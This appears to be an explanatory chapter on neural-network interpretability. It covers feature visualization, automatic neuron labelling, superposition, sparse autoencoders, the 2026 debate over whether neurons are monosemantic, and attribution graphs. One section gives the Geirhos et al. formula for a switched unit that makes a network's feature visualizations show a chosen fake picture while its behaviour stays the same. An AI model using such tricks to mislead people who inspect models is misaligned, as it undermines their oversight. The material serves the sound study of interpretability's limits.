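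So feature visualizations carry information, but the ordinary photographs that Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline carried more. The task was also fairly easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

*How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which activated the unit more. This is close to what a reader of an attribution display wants to know. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 67% with feature visualizations. Natural examples helped about as much as the visualizations, so neither added much.

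Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) attacked the pictures more directly in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They built networks whose feature visualizations showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. In simplified form, the trick is a unit with a switch:

unit = ReLU(a − Mk) + ReLU(d − M(1 − k))

Here a is the ordinary detector, d is a detector for the fake picture, M is a large constant, and k is 0 on photographs and 1 on synthetic images. On photographs the unit equals a. The optimizer starts from noise, where k is 1, so it moves toward the fake picture, which raises d.

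Nobody suspects that ordinary training deliberately produces such switches, but Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unmodified network processes visualizations and photographs. Through much of the network, the activations from a class's visualization were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. An optimized image can therefore activate a unit through a path that photographs seldom use. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, feature visualization can't guarantee a correct account of what a unit does.

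### Automatic labels

Language models have far too many units for people to label by hand. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) handed the job to GPT-4, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activated a neuron strongly, with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy sees only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
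3. The score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

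A common alternative turns the second step into classification. The judge reads the label and decides which passages activate the unit, so guessing scores 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses this score to compare a model in which only a few neurons can be active at once with an ordinary model of the same width. The 100 neurons scored in the sparse model averaged 0.866, against 0.667 for the ordinary model. One sparse neuron responded to planning verbs such as "plan" and "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story.

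High classification accuracy is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because most of the passages the label picks out may not activate the neuron. For example, a label might let a judge correctly classify 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and 95% of those that don't. If the neuron fires on 1% of passages, then out of 10,000 passages the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six flagged passages activates the neuron.

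Displays that include attribution have a separate problem, because a label based on activating text describes a neuron's input, while the neuron's contribution depends on what it writes to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a neuron in layer 28 pushes the model toward the token "John" on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. If a display put this description beside the neuron's contribution to "John", the label would confuse readers even though the number was correct.

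### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

No single label fits a polysemantic unit. The standard example is a neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron just happened to acquire responses to both cats and cars, which had no underlying feature in common as far as anyone could tell. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found a neuron that responds to six unrelated sequences of words, and another that responds to French text.

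The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Suppose three features A, B and C share two units, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the units' activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

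| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, both readings drop by half. This interference does little harm if the features rarely appear together, and accepting it lets the network represent three features with two units. But unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to both B and C, so neither unit has a single meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes how, in small models built to study this, the most common and important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share.

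Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the diagonals of two units, (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both units respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features and rotating the axes would separate them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, a rotation of this kind (principal components of the activations) gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than single neurons. The things a neuron responds to may also only look unrelated. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The examples would seem unrelated to the researcher, although the direction has one exact meaning.

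### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the features are there but no single neuron shows them, and one has to look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rebuild an activation vector x from a long list of feature activations f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes using many features at once. Each column of D is a feature's direction. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would learn the three directions and have a separate feature for each of A, B and C. An interface could then label those features instead of the two mixed units.

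*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the image model where the problem first came up. Researchers had already found neurons in that model that detect curves at various orientations, but some orientations were missing. The autoencoder found features for some of the missing orientations and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

The training objective rewards short descriptions, even when they don't match the model's own features. If A and B often appear together, an autoencoder with a spare feature can give the pair its own direction, (0.5, 0.87). It then needs one activation of 1 instead of two activations of 1, which halves the penalty. A reader would see a feature for "A and B" that the model, by construction, doesn't have.

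Labels for these features have also proved less precise than early examples suggested. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview, describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The overview also reports that teams who decomposed the same model got different features.

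### Features from random networks

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder trained on its activations has no concepts to discover. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on random and trained Pythia models of several sizes. Their features received similar scores for their automatic labels, and the usual measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

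This can happen because a random network still gives the token "nature" the same starting vector each time, and its random layers keep much of that information. The autoencoder can therefore find structure that comes from the text, such as a feature that fires on "nature". A language model can then label the feature "the word nature", and that label predicts the activations very well.

One reply to this finding is that the problem is the label score, which gives top scores to trivial features, and that trained models may still contain features worth finding. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had already run the same control on a one-layer model. They found that many of the random model's features responded to single tokens, and they couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest. Heap and colleagues likewise found that features from trained models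 were more abstract, in that they responded to a wider variety of tokens, especially in later layers.

That defense seems fair, but it does little to help someone reading a display, who usually has only the label and perhaps its score. These don't show whether the feature reflects something the model learned. Intervening on the feature can show this, because amplifying a meaningful feature in a trained model should change the output in a way that matches the label.

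### Are neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, questions whether the field needed to move away from neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the original case for polysemanticity. He now argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons in modern models have one main function, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

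He begins with the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1. After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says an October 30 revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

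The new label is better than the old one in a way that can be checked, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. The new label still doesn't fully explain the response to cat legs. The choice of label matters in a display because, if this neuron contributed to "tabby cat", a reader of the old label might wonder whether the network had detected a car.

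Cammarata also reexamines the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of these neurons that later neurons would read back out. He now says that no later neurons read the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but didn't mix unrelated things.

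In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from people doing the Borowski task on nine models. They found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Both this result and Cammarata's can be true, because he changed one architecture deliberately and judged the neurons with better tools. But his result is little evidence about models that other people train.

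### The audits of language models

The figures that drew the most attention are for language models. The 2023 OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. A neuron's *pole* is one sign of its activation, positive or negative. In a preliminary audit of the newer Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

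The jump from 1.7% to 70% mostly reflects a change in the criterion. In 2023 a neuron passed if a machine-written label predicted its activations token by token, while in 2026 it passed if an investigator could say what its main function was. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points, so almost all the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning. Counting poles loosens the criterion further for Qwen, since a neuron with unrelated positive and negative meanings can count as two clean poles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *I Can See Everything*, a largely favorable commentary, that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. Cammarata himself says that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

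He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding to offshoots of its original pattern during training. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr" and on strings of encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words. Each case is convincing on its own, but a determined investigator can find a link between almost any two things, and a reader relying on the label "iy" is unlikely to expect "do it yourself".

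Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worried that someone might understand part of what a neuron does but miss what it does in combination. For example, a detector of pointed objects might become part of a harmful plan only when it fires together with a representation of socks.

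### The companion paper and its critics

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then tested the descriptions. A judge given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast, for the reason given above. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activations simulated from the description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any substitution could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

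The substitution test is the best evidence for labels in this dispute, because a vague or wrong description would produce activations that don't help the model. The test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, since zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by 2.9%. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

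That sparsity figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is included and all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, to stay within the same loss. Ordinary dense models need a larger share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, too many for anyone to read even if every neuron had a perfect label.

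The same study suggests that experts may make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron inside an expert receives only the tokens that the model routes there, so it may seem to specialize because the routing has already sorted its inputs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, and it hasn't yet published the labeling study it plans as a test of the 90% claim.

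Other recent work supports using neurons but doesn't establish how many have a single meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. This conflicts with the earlier result on Pythia-70M, where neurons did far worse. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many learned features as "neurons in disguise".

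Shone and Dunlap instead ask what a neuron adds to the output on a given prompt. They find that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still mean different things on different prompts, but an attribution display explains one prompt at a time, so it could label each neuron by what it added on that prompt. The neuron in layer 28 would then get the label "John" on both prompts.

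## How do attribution graphs display a language model's computation?

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that draws the steps between a prompt and the next token as a graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Like the single-prompt labels that Shone and Dunlap's work suggests, each graph covers one prompt. The graph's units are features from a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues preferred to neurons because of superposition. The graph shows activation and attribution together, since each node is something that was active on the prompt and each edge is how much one node contributed to another.

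### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so its features describe the model's state at one point. Features at an early point affect features at a later one partly through the thousands of nonlinear neurons in the MLP layer between them. A *transcoder* instead takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Its features replace the neurons, so attention and normalization are the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next.

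An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but helps predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true output of the MLP there. The feature activations a(ℓ) and the prediction ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to and including ℓ

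JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each row of E(ℓ) is a feature's *encoder vector*, which determines what the feature responds to. Each column of D(k→ℓ) is a *decoder vector*, which is what a feature in layer k adds to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimizes

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and penalizes bad predictions, and the second runs over all features and penalizes active ones. The vector dᵢ concatenates all of feature i's decoder vectors, so pairing a small activation with a large decoder doesn't avoid the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, each strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss, and the penalty roughly counts active features.

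The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in attribution graphs because each feature can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy, the average path from token to logit was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

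The shorter, cross-layer graph can also omit interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other in turn. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, even though it may take place in the model.

### The replacement model

Substituting the transcoder's predictions for the MLP outputs gives the *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular prompt, because errors in early layers compound in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt, with three changes:

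1. At every layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant.
2. Fix every attention weight at its value in the original model on that prompt.
3. Fix the divisor in every normalization step in the same way.

On that prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same logits as the original. The logits would match even if the transcoder were badly trained, because the constants correct its errors, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Attention and normalization are fixed to make the remaining computation linear. Relevance patching also holds both constant.

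### Why a feature's inputs add up

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens' starting vectors, the active features, the errors from the first change above, and the output logits. A feature that is active at three positions gets three nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is a *virtual weight*, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source's activation. This is activation times gradient again, and here it is exact because everything between the two features is linear.

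The virtual weight combines the source's decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector:

w(s→t) = Σ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e(t)

The sum covers every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads the stream. The matrix J(ℓ) carries a vector from the source's position and layer to the target's along every linear route, including those through attention heads as well as the residual stream. One backward pass from the target, with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors, gives all the target's incoming edges, so the whole graph needs about one backward pass per active feature.

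A feature's *pre-activation* is its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. It equals the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of vectors, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Suppose, in a made-up example with no attention or normalization, that the target's encoder vector is (1, −1) and that three sources have written to the stream:

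| Source | Vector in the stream | Edge to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Token | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Feature with activation 2 and decoder (2, 0.5) | (4, 1) | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Error | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Sum | (7, 3) | 4 |

The full stream is (7, 3), and its dot product with (1, −1) is also 4. A fixed normalization divisor of 2 would halve every edge and the total. If the divisor could vary, removing one source would change the scale of all the others, so each source's contribution would depend on the other sources.

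The edges into a target feature add up to its pre-activation. Suppose the pre-activation is 4 and the threshold is 2, so the activation is also 4. Removing a source feature whose edge is 3 lowers the pre-activation to 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 4, to 0. An edge is therefore the source's exact contribution to the target's pre-activation, but removing the source can change the activation by a different amount.

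Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them. A reader who follows a path back to an error node can't trace it any further.

### Influence and pruning

With about a hundred features active at each position, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ranking nodes by their direct edges to the logit would miss any that act through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute each node's *influence*, which counts every path:

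1. Replace each edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to the logit, and add up the results for all paths.

If A is now the matrix of shares, then A² contains the paths of two steps, A³ those of three, and so on. The influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

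The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

An attribution graph might have one token, one feature, one error node and one logit. The logit gets 0.75 of its input from the feature and 0.25 directly from the token. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from the error node.

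| Node | Direct influence | Through the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Feature | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |
| Error | none | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The token's direct edge is a third as large as the feature's, but the token has more total influence. The total influences of the token and the error node sum to 1, since every path starts at one or the other.

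Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them, starting from the top, as long as their combined share of the total stays within a threshold. In the toy graph, the influences total 1.75. The token accounts for 49% of that, and the token and feature together account for 91%, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps both and drops the error node. The usual threshold of 0.8 would drop the feature too, but only because the graph is so small. A second step removes weak edges and by default keeps those that carry 98% of the remaining influence.

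Ameisen and colleagues report figures for a prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym. *Completeness* is the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph explains. Anything removed by pruning counts as unexplained.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers completeness by 0.17. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

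Taking absolute values ranks a node that counts strongly against the answer as high as one that counts strongly for it. This seems right for deciding what to display, and the edges on screen keep their signs. Cancellation is harder to handle. If a feature has inputs of 10 and −9, their shares are 53% and 47%, so both look important even though together they contribute only 1.

### What a reader sees and does

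*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface with four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph and has a control for pruning it further. When the reader clicks a node, the second shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. The third describes the selected feature and has a place to type a label. The fourth shows the nodes the reader has pinned and the edges between them, which gradually form a small diagram of the computation.

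A feature's description covers both its activations and its direct effects on the output. For activations, it shows text passages with the feature's activation highlighted on each token. Ameisen and colleagues include passages with weak and middling activations as well as the strongest ones, so a reader can check whether the feature's meaning holds at its activation level on the prompt. For effects, the description lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most through its direct connection to the logits. A label based only on activating text would miss these effects, as happened with the "John" neuron in Llama.

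The two lists help label different features. Many features in early layers are *input features*, which respond to a particular token or a few related ones and are easy to label from their passages. Many in late layers are *output features*, which promote a particular token and are easy to label from their list of tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so a reader often has to look at the neighboring nodes as well to label them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

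The reader then combines nodes that play the same role on the prompt into *supernodes*. Features are often narrower than the role a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all of them. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and that larger transcoders had narrower features.

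The features in a supernode depend on the prompt and on the person who groups them. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues made one supernode from features for the name "Michael", for Jordan and for other celebrities. They also included a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They accepted such features if the relevant part of their meaning applied to the prompt. This grouping is reasonable for one prompt, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram can't tell that the box labeled "Michael Jordan" contains a "synergy" feature.

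### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model can't have memorized the acronym.

The graph contains three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode. This supernode feeds a group of features that promote D as the first letter of the continuation. "Analytics" feeds a feature that promotes A as the second letter, and "Group" feeds features that promote G as the last. These lead to features for "DA" and "DAG" and then to the logit. Other features, which respond to being inside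 an acronym or to an N at the start of one, also raise the logit.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph can't show.

To test the graph, the researchers set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value and ran the original model with its attention weights fixed. Suppressing the supernode for each word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA". Reversing the feature for a second letter A had little effect on the answer until they multiplied its value by −5 instead of −1. They attribute the weak effect at −1 partly to the supernode's size, since it contains one feature and the supernode for a first letter D contains six.

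Some of this agreement is nearly automatic, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. An edge measures the linear effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder, so changing the first feature while keeping attention fixed will almost always confirm the edge. Effects two or more steps away, such as that of "Digital" on "DA" or on the final answer, are the informative ones, because they match the graph only if the original model's MLPs respond as it predicts.

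### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Arithmetic has an advantage over ordinary text because one can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly which ones activate a feature. A feature that depends on the total appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a grid.

The graph shows the calculation split into parallel paths. One path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths use approximate sizes and activate a feature for a sum near 92. Together, the paths narrow the answer to 95.

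Features for particular pairs, which Ameisen and colleagues call *lookup table features*, are there for a mathematical reason. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

Suppose a feature was meant to detect any pair that adds up to 5. It would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and features for single pairs provide it.

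Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. This supports the separation into two paths better than it supports any exact account of how the last digit arises. The model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining number twice. But when the feature for a number ending in 9 was suppressed, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would give.

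The full plots also exposed errors in the labels. Ameisen and colleagues had used ordinary text examples to label the feature for 6 + 9, and took it to mean "a sum ending in 5" because that is what came next in the text. They could correct this mistake by checking every possible sum, but there is no complete list of cases to check for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request.

In a review of work by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds two particular numbers but not directly how it adds any two numbers in general. They also cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs contain lookup tables. Transcoder training rewards features for preserving information but not its geometry, so the graphs may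 break a single smooth structure into many separate pieces.

### Attention and inactive features

Attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to a particular word, which can be the most interesting part of how it reached an answer. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

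The match score behind an attention weight is the dot product of a query and a key. If the query is a sum of contributions from features at the reading position, and the key is a sum of contributions from features at the position it reads, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ M(i, j)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features i and j at the two positions, and M(i, j) is how well those features match for that head. For "Aunt Sally", we would expect a large term that pairs "this word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt with "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". The difficulty is the number of terms. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs for those two positions alone, and several heads may contribute.

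*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions of this kind and adds the results to attribution graphs. The method came out in July 2025 but has been slow to reach public tools. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) still holds attention fixed and lists attention attribution as future work. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has since added graphs that trace attention, using methods from the research group OpenMOSS.

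The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. To explain why the model gives a confident answer about Michael Jordan, a graph would need to show that the "can't answer" features were off and what turned them off. Conductance can credit a unit for switching off because it compares the input with a baseline, which a graph of active features lacks. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by running a second prompt about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features that were active on either prompt.

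### Public tools

According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski developed the open-source circuit-tracer library as Anthropic Fellows, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The library computes a graph from a single prompt. By default, it traces the most likely next tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Users can also set any feature to a new value and see how the output changes.

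People can run the library in a browser on Neuronpedia, without programming. Lindsey and colleagues count more than 7,000 graphs made there. One shows how the small model Gemma-2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features that promote "Austin", but the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The graph suggests that the model used both routes, which a person couldn't learn by testing only its answers.

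The tools work on downloadable models once someone has trained transcoders for them. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists sets for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-OSS 20B. Most of the sets are per-layer because cross-layer transcoders have many more decoder vectors to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor for Gemma-2 2B, and one with 5 million features about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye and colleagues have published software for training cross-layer transcoders and used it on Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s. The extra training time may not always be worthwhile, because Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically.

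### Automatic descriptions

Labeling and grouping the nodes of one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping methods, such as clustering features by their decoder vectors, but none could produce all the kinds of group they needed.

ADAG, which Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, groups units by what they do on a set of related prompts. It uses MLP neurons, though the method would also work with transcoder features. For each neuron, it computes an *attribution profile*, which records how much each input token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It measures how similar two neurons are on each part of the profile and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.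 Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on the answer therefore end up in different groups.

If a group contains neurons with opposite contributions, those contributions cancel, as they did in channel attribution. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs of neurons that ADAG grouped together had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

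ADAG then has language models describe each group and scores each description by how well another model can predict the group's profile from it. Arora and colleagues compared descriptions written by people and by language models for eight groups, using questions about state capitals. Predictions from the human descriptions had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true input attributions, compared with 0.77 for the models' descriptions. For contributions to the output, the averages were 0.65 for the human descriptions and 0.81 for the models'. The models' descriptions therefore did about as well or better by this measure, but it tests how useful a description is to a language model, not to a human reader.

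Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried something simpler. They gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature, along with the prompt and the likeliest answers, and asked it to sort the features into supernodes:

1. The model groups and names the 50 most influential features.
2. It assigns the rest to those groups in batches of 50, or leaves them out.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

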